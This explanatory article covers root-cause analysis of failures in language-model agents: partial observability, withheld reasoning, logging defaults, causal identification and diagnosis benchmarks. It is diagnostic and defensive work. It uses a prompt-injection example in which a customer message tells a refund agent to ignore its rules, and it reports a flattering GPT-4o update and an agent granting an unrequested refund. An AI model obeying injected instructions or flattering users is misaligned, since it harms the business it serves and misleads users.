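# Partial observability in language model systems and confidence in root-cause analysis

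## What root-cause analysis asks of a language model system

Root-cause analysis is the search for the factor whose correction would have prevented a failure, rather than the failure's symptoms. Engineers who run large cloud services rely on it because one broken component can set off alarms in many healthy ones. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) defines the task in that setting as identifying the originating fault behind a system failure. Businesses now use systems built around language models for customer service and programming, and regulators want to know why those systems go wrong. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked developers for a root-cause analysis of incidents, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that the EU had not yet described how to carry one out or what information to base it on.

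Root-cause analysis is harder for a language model than for a web server because the model's behaviour is partly random and an investigator usually has only part of what went into it.

### How text becomes action

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. The model's input is its context, which can hold the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the system has fetched. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) breaks the computation into four stages. First, the software encodes the tokens as numbers. Second, it passes them through a stack of layers that combine information from different positions. Third, it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Fourth, it picks one token, either the most likely or one drawn at random according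 to the probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations, but most users receive only the text.

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the usual template as running the model over a growing text log of past actions and observations. When the model writes a request to search a database, the surrounding software (the scaffolding) runs the search and pastes the result into the context for the next step. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put this in symbols, in essence as

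$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t), \qquad H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the outside world returned, $H_t$ is the history, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its trained parameters $\theta$. According to *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), agents take tens to hundreds of steps per task, and a customer-service agent alternates between database queries and messages to the customer. A mistake at step 3 is still in the history at step 30 unless the scaffolding has removed it.

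Developers work backwards from the trace, the recorded sequence of steps with whatever inputs, outputs and tool results the system logged. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, but a trace may not include it. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that the usual log is the agent's own record of itself and does not show what the programs the agent launches do.

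### A refund that should not have gone out

Suppose an online shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The limit appears in both the support agent's opening instructions and a policy document that the agent can look up. A customer writes about an order that arrived 45 days ago. The agent finds the order, retrieves the refund policy, decides that the customer qualifies, calls the payment tool and sends a confirmation. At least five explanations for the mistaken refund are plausible.

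1. The search tool retrieved an outdated policy, from a time when the limit was 60 days. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy of failures among agents that work together, has an entry for misapplying the moment at which a policy takes effect relative to an irreversible action.
2. The conversation ran long, the scaffolding summarised its early part, and the summary left out the 30-day rule. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on AgentOps*, describe a close relative: many agent frameworks keep only a sliding window of recent text, which can push the original instructions out of the context.
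3. The customer's message carried hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses this version of the case, with a message telling the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund.
4. The sampling was unlucky. On most runs the model would have refused, and this time the random draw went the other way.
5. Training left the model with a tendency to please. Users often reward agreeable answers over correct ones, and developers train on that feedback.

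The fifth explanation has a well-known precedent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users. Ezell and colleagues recount that even OpenAI was unsure why. It suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

The explanations matter because they call for different repairs. Updating the document index does not prevent prompt injection, and retraining the model makes little sense if the failure came from an unlucky random sample. More than one explanation can also be true. If the 30-day rule had still been in the context, the old document might have done no harm, so the faulty summary and the faulty search may each have been necessary for the failure. Some reliability engineers reject the term "root cause" because accidents in complex systems tend to need several conditions at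 once, and singling one out can end an inquiry too early. The definition above meets this objection if it allows more than one root cause per failure. Ezell and colleagues also allow for several causes, treating incidents as the end of a chain that runs from system factors such as training and scaffolding, through contextual factors such as tools and malicious inputs, to the agent's own error in understanding or deciding.

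### Interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model makes the word "caused" precise. It is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some random noise. For the refund one might write the decision as

$$D = f(P, S, M, W, U),$$

where $P$ is the retrieved policy, $S$ the summary, $M$ the customer's message, $W$ the model's trained weights and $U$ the luck of the draw. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream follow. The notation $do(P = \text{current})$ means that somebody swaps in the current policy, leaves the other inputs alone and lets the agent carry on.

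A counterfactual question is about the particular run that went wrong, such as whether this refund would have gone out if the agent had retrieved the current policy. Answering it takes three steps, and *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a language model do all three in a single pass. Abduction is inferring the run's unrecorded circumstances, including its noise, from the record. Action is changing the suspected cause. Prediction is working out what would then have happened, with those circumstances held fixed.

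Shah models a whole agent run in this way. Because the model draws its actions at random, an intervention produces a range of outcomes, which can be estimated by running the agent forward many times. Suppose wrong refunds fall from 60 in 100 runs to 20 in 100 when the agent is given the current policy document. The document clearly affects how often refunds go wrong, but concluding that it mattered in the run under investigation requires a further inference, since some runs go wrong with either document.

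### Four claims about one failure

An incident report can easily combine four separate claims: that a failure happened, that it began at a particular step, that a particular factor caused it, and that a particular fix will prevent it from happening again.

To establish that the system failed, an investigator must compare an outcome with a standard, here the delivery date and the policy in force. This can be difficult because a payment tool that works correctly on a bad instruction produces no error message. Qian and colleagues describe an agent that refunds a customer who had only asked about a delayed shipment, because it has a stored memory of earlier refunds that earned high scores. The customer may well be pleased with the refund. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather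 than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Locating the step requires a comparison with a run that never took place. Wang and colleagues set out the standard definition, which comes from the Who&When benchmark for diagnosing failed agent runs. Let $f(\sigma)$ be 1 if the run $\sigma$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $g(\sigma, i)$ be the run with step $i$ corrected. Step $i$ is at fault if

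$$f(\sigma) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(g(\sigma, i)) = 1.$$

Several steps can pass this test. Blocking the call to the payment tool would have saved the money, and so would a different decision one step earlier. Investigators therefore look for the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Shah calls it a category error to blame the payment call, which only carried out an earlier decision. Wang and colleagues find the definition too narrow, since a badly written prompt can doom a run before its first step.

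The decisive step shows where a run went wrong, but the third claim is about which factor caused the failure. If the old document caused the refund, the decisive step is the retrieval. If a hidden instruction, an unlucky draw or a trained eagerness to please caused it, the decisive step is the decision to refund, so finding that step does not distinguish between the three. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) computes "Causal Responsibility Scores" for the steps of a failed run by intervening on them, but a high score for the decision would not distinguish between them either. That requires evidence that varies one factor while holding the others fixed, such as a rerun without the suspicious sentence in the customer's message. The natural test for chance is to compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, as in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level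 Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), because neither the task nor the model can then account for the difference in outcome. A trained tendency is the hardest to test this way, because few investigators can produce a version of the model with a different training history.

The last claim, about the fix, is a forecast for future runs, and good diagnosis does not guarantee it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict when an agent's run was heading for failure. It scored 0.94 on a scale (the AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then let it step in, by undoing the agent's latest action or by adding a warning to its context. One agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark fell by about 26 percentage points. The arithmetic is simple. If a share $p$ of runs would fail without help, and stepping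 in rescues a share $r$ of those but derails a share $d$ of the rest, then

$$\Delta\text{Success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, where another agent failed about 89% of the time, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%. That puts the threshold at 82%, so interruptions should have helped a little, and in the full test the best variant added 2.8 points.

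These interruptions were crude, and replacing an outdated document is a more targeted repair than a warning. The result still shows that being able to identify which runs fail doesn't mean being able to prevent the failures. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) studies coding agents, whose failures may come from a difficult task, a weak model or chance. It recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Otherwise an action can get credit for a success that came only from trying again.

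A fix can also work when the cause is unknown. If the shop requires a manager to approve every refund, that may well prevent the next bad refund even if nobody learns what caused the first.

### Inferring a hidden state from outputs

In control theory, observability is the degree to which one can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960. For example, if a cart rolls along a track at constant speed, an observer who records its position at two known times can calculate its speed and therefore knows its whole state. Even a long record of the speed alone would not be enough to work out where the cart started.

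Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. If the model's entire input is visible text, an observer can reconstruct its state, which is the window of recent tokens from which the model computes everything else. This is no longer guaranteed when there is a hidden system prompt, meaning developer instructions that the user cannot read. The team gave two models different one-token hidden prompts and recorded up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden states with identical output made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama-2-7B. They also built a hidden prompt under which the answer began exactly as it did under a harmless one but later recommended a link. Both models are old, but the argument applies to a model of any size that has an input the observer cannot see.

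If two situations produce the same distribution of text, no amount of that text will show which one occurred. Mason and Anand prove a version of this under explicit assumptions. For example, ten thousand refund confirmations would not show whether the search tool or the summary was at fault, but a single copy of the context from when the agent made its decision might.

For an investigator, partial observability means that the available record leaves out variables that influenced what the system did. In *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), observability means structured logging of model calls, tool calls, memory reads and writes, and decision branches. A system can have excellent logs in that sense that still omit the variable that mattered. Planning research, including *Belief-State Engine*, uses "partial observability" for what an agent cannot see of its surroundings.

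### Causal confidence

There is no settled definition of "causal confidence" to describe how sure an investigator can be of a cause, and studies in related fields measure different things.

- *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) records how confident people report being when they judge cause and effect from charts.
- *Towards Automated Causal Discovery* (2024) resamples a dataset many times and counts how often an algorithm draws the same causal arrow. It warns against reading that share as the probability that the arrow is real.
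- *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (2023) deals with confidence intervals for the size of an effect, which are invalid if the algorithm inferred the wrong causal structure beforehand.
- *Ancestral Causal Inference* (2016) has a score that tends to zero, however much data arrives, when a causal claim is not identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions do not fix a single answer.

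The last of these comes closest to what an incident investigator needs, because an investigator should reach no verdict when the record cannot settle the question. For failures of language model systems, causal confidence can be defined as how strongly the evidence justifies believing that a named factor caused a given failure. The closest formal measure is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the failure would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. The available data may only narrow this probability to a range.

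The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) that once we have observed the consequences of an event, our confidence in that event depends on whether we can explain the same observations in other ways. This is a reason to tie the definition to rival explanations, such as the five we can give for the wrong refund.

A diagnosing program's stated confidence is different from the confidence that the evidence warrants. Elastic, a software vendor, publishes a report template in which an AI agent gives each hypothesis a confidence value and lists what the data could not settle. The list is more informative than the confidence value. Mason and Anand asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers to factual questions. The models' stated confidence tended to be higher when their answers were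 wrong, with scores of 0.28 to 0.36 where guessing would score 0.5. These figures don't carry over directly to incident diagnosis, which is a different task, but they are reason enough to check a stated confidence of 0.9 before acting on it.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a taxonomy of AI failures with a coarser scale, which marks each assigned cause as "known" or "potential". An investigator who finds a hidden instruction in the refund trace can mark it as "potential" right away, but marking it as "known" would require evidence that the refund would not have gone out without the instruction.

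## What investigators cannot see

The mistaken refund depended on the text the model received, its reasoning, the computation inside the network, the state of the shop's other software, the provider's servers and the model's training. Usually nobody can see all of these. In the table below, the shop rents its model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and uses it over the internet.

| Layer | User (the customer) | Application developer (the shop) | Model provider |
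|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled context | Own messages and the replies | Everything the scaffolding sent, if the shop logged it | Everything it received, for as long as it keeps requests |
| Reasoning text | Usually nothing | A summary or nothing | All of it |
| Activations | Nothing | Nothing | Can record or recompute them |
| Tool and process state | The outcome, such as a payment | Its own systems, if it logged them | Only what the scaffolding put into the context |
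| Serving stack | Nothing | Model name, settings, response times, errors | All of it |
| Training history | Nothing | Whatever the provider publishes | All of it |

A shop can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, since anyone can download the model's trained parameters. It then has most of the access that a provider has, but it still cannot see the training history.

### The assembled context

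When the agent decided on the refund, the context held the system prompt, whatever remained of the conversation after summarising, the retrieved policy and the customer's message. With a copy of that text, an investigator could test the first three explanations directly by checking whether the policy gave a 60-day limit, whether the 30-day rule was still in the context and whether the message contained instructions to the agent.

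The shop may not have such a copy. It can look up the system prompt's template in its code, but the scaffolding added the search results and the summary while the agent was running. The summary is especially hard to recover because, if a language model wrote it, generating it again may produce a different summary that keeps the 30-day rule.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that a log of an agent's outputs gives the order of events but not the information each component had when it acted. The shop would know from the log that the agent searched for the policy before deciding, but not what the search returned or whether the result was still in the context a few steps later.

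Even with a perfect copy of the context, investigators cannot rule out either of the last two explanations, because unlucky sampling and a trained tendency to please can both produce a refund from the same text.

### Reasoning that providers withhold

A reasoning model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, according to OpenAI. Developers can now read less of this text than they once could. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the later Claude 4 models as returning a summary.

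Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, says that no setting currently returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. Developers can instead receive a summary written by a different model, which newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 omit unless the developer requests it. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. Several of its models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default, in which developers receive only the final output unless they request summaries. OpenAI's developer interface gives the number of reasoning tokens but not their content.

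Suppose the refund agent's context contained both an outdated policy and a suspicious message. The agent's reasoning might indicate which one it relied on, although written reasoning can omit what drove an answer. If the investigator sees only another model's summary of that reasoning, and the summary doesn't mention the suspicious message, the investigator can't tell whether the agent ignored the message or the summarizer left it out.

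Hidden reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation can also be part of a model's input. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive this reasoning by default, where it is available, in a form that developers cannot read. The refund agent might have wrongly concluded early on that the order arrived 15 days ago. That conclusion could still be in the context when the agent issued the refund, but the shop's log of visible messages would not contain it. Each response from OpenAI includes a field that indicates whether the model could use reasoning from earlier turns, so the shop can at least record that its copy of the context may be incomplete.

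Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each reasoning block. When the developer's software returns a tool's result, it sends this copy back unchanged, and Anthropic's server decrypts it. A developer who stores complete responses may therefore already have the evidence they need, but only Anthropic can decrypt it.

Open-weight models are an exception. OpenAI does not offer the raw reasoning of the models it hosts itself, but developers who host its open-weight gpt-oss models can access it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how they should handle it.

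### Activations

Few organisations would store activations for every customer message. If each of a model's 80 layers produces 8,192 numbers per token, every token adds about 655,000 numbers, or 1.3 megabytes at two bytes per number. A 30,000-token context would take up about 39 gigabytes.

Storing activations is often unnecessary, because anyone with the model's weights and the exact tokens can recompute them, apart from small numerical differences. This is possible only if someone kept the context, including any hidden reasoning. The shop cannot recompute activations for a rented model because it does not have the weights.

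Activations are harder to interpret than to obtain. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, ranks them as the most faithful signal of what a model represents internally, but notes that reading them requires access to the network and special techniques. LLM Agents Survey's *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* describes research on these inner layers as active but immature. In the refund case, activations might help distinguish the third explanation from the fifth by indicating whether the network treated the customer's message as an instruction or had a more general tendency to agree.

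### Tool and process state

A good trace includes what the search tool returned. If the tool returned an outdated policy, the reason lies in the document index, which the trace usually does not cover. An employee may have uploaded the new policy without deleting the old one, or the index may not have refreshed since the change. If the index refreshes overnight, an investigator who repeats the search the next morning will get the right document and may wrongly rule out the search as the cause of the error.

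The shop can investigate its own index and payment system if it kept their logs. When an outside company runs the search tool, the shop may see only the reply. The model provider sees even less, because it receives only the tool output that the scaffolding puts in the context. LLM Agents Survey points out that restoring a run to an earlier point would require the context, the state of the tools and any effects on the outside world. A refund that has already reached the customer's bank is one such effect.

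Some steps involve no model call. For example, in one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, a component runs code directly on the command line. A recorder that captures only model calls would miss that step unless its output appeared in a later call's context. This gap is serious because components that browse the web, handle files or edit code were responsible for roughly half of the failures in their collection.

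### Servers and training

The serving stack is the software and hardware that run the model. The provider controls it and can record graphics processor (GPU) timings, memory use and traffic between machines. The shop sees little beyond the model's name, the settings the shop chose, response times and error messages. Sampling happens in the serving stack, so this layer is relevant to the fourth explanation, the unlucky draw. It may also hide a cause that is not among the five, such as a server fault that changed the model's output.

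Ordinary monitoring can miss infrastructure faults. Sisodia gives the example of fragmented GPU memory, which can make a server occasionally drop requests while it still passes standard health checks. Sisodia also finds that no existing system connects signals from the model with those from the infrastructure. If a model's confidence is low, for example, an operator cannot tell whether the question was hard or the server was short of memory.

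Training history is the hardest evidence to get. Only the provider knows which examples and user feedback went into the model, so the shop mostly cannot check the fifth explanation. Sisodia's survey divides monitoring into five layers, from activations down to GPU traces, and none of them covers training history. The shop's best clue is the exact version name of the model that replied. If the previous version refuses the refund far more often in the same context, something that changed between the versions matters, but they may differ in hundreds of ways. Even a provider with complete records has to work out which part of the training had the effect, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery.

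### What logs contain by default

Developers could have recorded some of this information but never turned recording on. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a draft standard for recording calls to language models from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. A span is OpenTelemetry's record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

By default, the span for a model call can include the names of the requested and responding models, the input and output token counts, settings such as sampling temperature, the reason the model stopped and any error. It leaves out the system prompt, the input messages and the model's reply. The span for a tool call includes the tool's name by default, but not its arguments or result. For a document search, the query and the list of retrieved documents are optional. OpenTelemetry's May 2026 guide *Inside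 the LLM Call* describes a separate setting that developers must turn on to capture content when monitoring the coding assistant VS Code Copilot.

Under these defaults, the refund's trace might show a model call with 6,200 input tokens, a search tool call, a second model call and a payment tool call that finished without error. It would not contain the customer's message, the policy, the delivery date or the amount. But a drop in input from 30,000 tokens to 6,000 between two calls would probably mean that the scaffolding had shortened the history, so the faulty summary would be worth checking first.

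Even with the optional fields turned on, a log can still lack information the investigator needs. For each retrieved document, OpenTelemetry specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the shop overwrites its refund policy whenever the limit changes and keeps the same identifier, a log with only those two fields does not show which version was retrieved. The investigator would need the document's text, which should appear in the next model call's input if the developer chose to record that too. Automatic recording may also miss tools that the developer's own code runs, so OpenTelemetry recommends that developers add those records by hand.

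OpenTelemetry has good reasons for these defaults. Prompts and replies are often large, which makes them expensive to store, and they may contain personal data to which regulations apply. An engineer who needs response times does not necessarily need to read customers' messages. The project therefore describes three approaches:

- Record no content, which is the default.
- Put the content in the trace, which suits testing before release, or systems whose storage complies with privacy rules.
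- Store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

The third approach also helps investigators because the software that uploads the content can run for every call, even though monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces. The standard is still in development. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, says the current version also makes recording content opt-in.

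Privacy filters can remove evidence along with personal data. If the shop deletes customers' messages from its traces, it also deletes any hidden instructions in them. A hash, which is a short code that is computed from a text and changes if the text does, is enough to answer some questions. LLM Agents Survey recommends labelling each trace with the version of the prompt template and a hash of the agent's configuration. The shop could also hash the retrieved policy and compare the result with the hashes of the policy's past versions. This would test the first explanation without storing customer data. It would not work for the customer's message, since the shop has no list of known messages to compare it with.

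### What missing inputs cost

Chen and colleagues measured how much a fuller record helps. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, draws on 380 runs of three agent systems, and 220 of those runs failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, accounts for 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed group of specialists, accounts for 91, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, accounts for 44. The tasks came from public benchmarks of general assistance, web research and programming.

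A small program between each agent system and its language model copied every request and response. The resulting traces have two parts:

- Metadata about the whole run, which includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.
- A record of each step, which includes the component that acted, its complete input, its output and the tool logs where available.

The traces include the assembled context and part of the tool state but not activations, server records or training history, although Chen and colleagues call this full observability. These traces are easier to publish than a real shop's because the tasks were public and the browser held no personal profile. Even so, the team filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers and checked each trace by hand before releasing it.

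Three people with experience of building such systems labelled the component and the step responsible for each failure. Their first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed. Their initial disagreement suggests that the responsible step can be debatable even when the inputs are available.

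The definition they applied differs slightly from that of the decisive step. They looked for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

Suppose a second agent checked refunds and failed to notice that the policy was outdated. The run could have recovered until that point, so Chen and colleagues would blame the checker. But the decisive step would still be the search, because correcting it would have prevented the refund. Deciding when failure became inevitable also takes some judgement when a model acts at random, since an unlikely continuation might still succeed.

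The team then had a language model, by default GPT-4o, diagnose the failures. In the "static agentic" method, the model could look through the trace and open individual steps but could not re-run anything. The model also received the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. The team repeated the diagnosis with parts of the trace removed.

| What the diagnosing model could read | Share of runs with the right component | Share of runs with the right step |
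|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Trace without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Trace without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 |

This is good evidence that the missing information matters, because the failures, labels and diagnosing method stayed the same. A simpler method, which gave the model the whole trace at once, showed a similar fall, with step accuracy dropping from 0.28 to 0.16. Removing the inputs lowered step accuracy more than removing the metadata. Removing both lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate losses, probably because the metadata and inputs overlap. An agent's prompt, for example, appears in both.

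The paper's headline figure is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is a relative gain in finding the right step:

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.17}{0.17} \approx 0.76.$$

The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more correct diagnoses among the 220 failures. Even with the full trace, the model picked the wrong step in about 70% of cases. The relative gain in identifying the responsible component is 22%.

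Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures from Who&When, the older benchmark, whose traces contain only the agents' outputs. They judged that at least 21% of these failures, or about 39, could not be attributed reliably. This figure is their own assessment, not an experimental result. For one such case, they recovered the missing inputs by re-running the original system, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. The re-run is useful as an illustration, but an agent may not behave the same way twice, so the recovered inputs may differ from those that led to the original failure.

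### Why full traces were not enough

Accuracy stayed low partly because early mistakes were harder to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the diagnosing model identified the faulty step in 52% of cases when that step fell in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it fell in the first third. A bad plan may do no visible harm until much later, when another component fails while trying to carry it out.

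Chen and colleagues also tried re-running the systems. In this "dynamic" method, the diagnosing model proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The software replayed the run to a suspect step, changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the supposed mistake, and checked whether the expected behaviour appeared in the next three steps. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% in identifying the step and from 65.9% to 66.7% in identifying the component. The gain in step accuracy is about seven runs out of 220, which could easily be chance.

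The researchers did not continue these replays to the end of the task. They had found that many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not make the run succeed, and a longer replay would add more random variation. Their test can therefore support the claim that a step went wrong locally, but it does not establish that correcting the step would have prevented the failure. The diagnosing model also supplied the description of correct behaviour, so a mistaken diagnosis could produce a mistaken test.

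GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of a full trace. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 failed runs with complete evaluation records, including configurations, logs and files from the agents' working environments. The median record was 286,000 tokens long. Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on its first attempt, measured by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both wrong and missed diagnoses. Asking it three more times to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479. When the researchers instead asked it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read, the score rose to 0.608.

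Opus 4.8 read only part of the available evidence. On another benchmark, where the median trace is about 100,000 tokens, it had read about 20,000 tokens after its first attempt and 24,000 after its fourth. Raj and colleagues found that models tend to settle early on a plausible explanation. Extra rounds did not help on benchmarks with short traces, where the first attempt had already covered most of the evidence. There, repeated challenges often led the model to abandon a correct answer.

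## Why the same record can fit several causes

When two explanations predict the same log entries, collecting more entries will not help tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Noise is a separate problem, which makes ten runs too few to estimate a failure rate reliably but is resolved by ten thousand runs.

### Two models of the refund agent

Suppose the shop has a log of 1,000 refund requests that missed the 30-day limit, so every refund among them was a mistake. The log records which version of the policy the agent retrieved and whether the refund went out. With the outdated policy, the agent issued 200 refunds in 500 cases. With the current policy, it issued 50 in 500. Write $x$ for retrieving the outdated policy, $x'$ for retrieving the current one, $y$ for a refund and $y'$ for a refusal. Then

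$$P(x) = 0.5, \qquad P(y \mid x) = 0.4, \qquad P(y \mid x') = 0.1.$$

The outdated policy appears to make a wrong refund four times as likely. The document model is the theory that it does. The agent is equally likely to retrieve either policy, regardless of anything else about the request. Under this model, 10% of requests would end in a refund with either policy, 30% only with the outdated one, and 60% with neither. The agent issues a refund when $U < 0.1 + 0.3X$, where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that represents luck, and $X$ is 1 for the outdated policy and 0 for the current one.

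In a rival theory, the age model, the document has no effect. Half of the orders are old, having arrived more than 40 days ago. The search tool ranks documents dated close to the order higher, so it returns the outdated policy for 80% of old orders and 20% of newer ones. The agent also often misreads the archive that holds the delivery dates of old orders. As a result, it wrongly refunds half of the old orders, whichever policy it has retrieved, and never wrongly refunds newer ones.

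| Age model | Outdated policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Old orders | 200 refunds in 400 requests | 50 in 100 |
| Newer orders | 0 in 100 | 0 in 400 |
| All requests | 200 in 500 | 50 in 500 |

The bottom row is exactly what the log contains. The order's age is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded factor that influences both the suspected cause and the failure. The two models are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same probability to everything the log records. Their predictions differ for what would happen if somebody always gave the agent the current policy. Under the document model, $P(y \mid do(x'))$ is 0.10, and wrong refunds would fall from 250 to 100. Under the age model, it is 0.25, and wrong refunds would stay at 250 even after the shop fixed its document index.

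If the log included each order's age, an investigator could compare orders of similar age and see that the policy made no difference. The shop can probably look up the ages, but it would do so only if somebody suspected that they matter, and there may be other common causes that nobody has thought of.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into a similar difficulty when they used real agent records to study where the malicious instructions that lead agents into unsafe actions come from. In a collection of 24,000 agent runs, replies from outside services carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. This high share mostly reflects how the collection was built, because its builders had put the instructions in service replies in 84.6% of the classified tasks. After adjustment, the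 odds of a successful attack were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for local files, with an uncertainty range from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with an effect in either direction or none.

### Traces made identical on purpose

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built pairs of failed agent runs to test whether language models notice when a trace is insufficient to identify the cause. In each simulated run, an agent system has to update a particular ticket, document or order. One component picks a reference to the wrong record, but nothing looks wrong until a later step uses the reference and changes that record. The two runs in a pair differ only in which component picked the wrong reference. If the trace omits the chosen reference, the two traces are identical byte for byte, so naming either component as the cause would be a guess.

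Zhu and Pu told five models to withhold a verdict when the evidence was insufficient. No model named a culprit when the ambiguous traces contained little other detail, but the results were very different when the traces contained a lot of it.

| Model | Named one origin anyway | Same, when asked to rule out rival origins first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
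| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for alternative origins also made it withhold a verdict more often when the trace contained enough evidence to identify the origin, in 34.0% of cases instead of 24.3%.

The experiment also shows which log fields make the origin identifiable. Without the chosen reference, accuracy at finding the faulty step was 0% for all five models. Without the documents and lookup tables that show what a reference points to, accuracy ranged from 9% to 66%. A compact trace was enough for 86% to 100% accuracy if it recorded which component acted, what it chose, what the choice pointed to, and the expected and actual results. Removing the details of tool inputs and state changes did not reduce accuracy for four of the five models. With only generic OpenTelemetry fields, the models detected nearly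 every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time.

These are artificial faults of closely related kinds, so the percentages won't carry over to a real shop.

### The probability of necessity

An investigator who cannot tell the document model from the age model may still be able to limit how much the document could have mattered. In symbols, the probability of necessity is

$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y),$$

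where $y'_{x'}$ means that the refund would not have gone out with the current policy. The log contains 200 cases in which the agent retrieved the outdated policy and issued the refund, and the probability of necessity is the share of them that the current policy would have prevented.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, worked out the tightest limits that data can put on this number without assumptions about the mechanism:

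$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(y) - P(y \mid do(x'))}{P(x,y)}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(y' \mid do(x')) - P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right).$$

The formula needs data from both logs and an experiment. In this example, the logs give $P(y) = 0.25$, $P(x,y) = 0.20$ and $P(x',y') = 0.45$. The experiment gives $P(y \mid do(x'))$.

The log records what the agent did in 500 cases with the outdated policy, but not what it would have done in those cases with the current one. The agent might have issued all 200 refunds anyway, as in the age model, or none of them. With the log alone, the probability of necessity can be anything from 0 to 1.

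**Logs, assuming no hidden common cause.** Now the requests that happened to get the current policy are a fair comparison group. They ended in a refund 10% of the time, so the other 500 would have produced about 50 refunds with the current policy. At most 50 of the 200 actual refunds would therefore have happened anyway, and at least 150 would not:

$$PN \ge \frac{0.4 - 0.1}{0.4} = 0.75.$$

The upper limit is still 1, because the 50 refunds might all have gone to customers whom the agent refused when it had the outdated policy. In that case, none of the 200 would have happened without the outdated policy.

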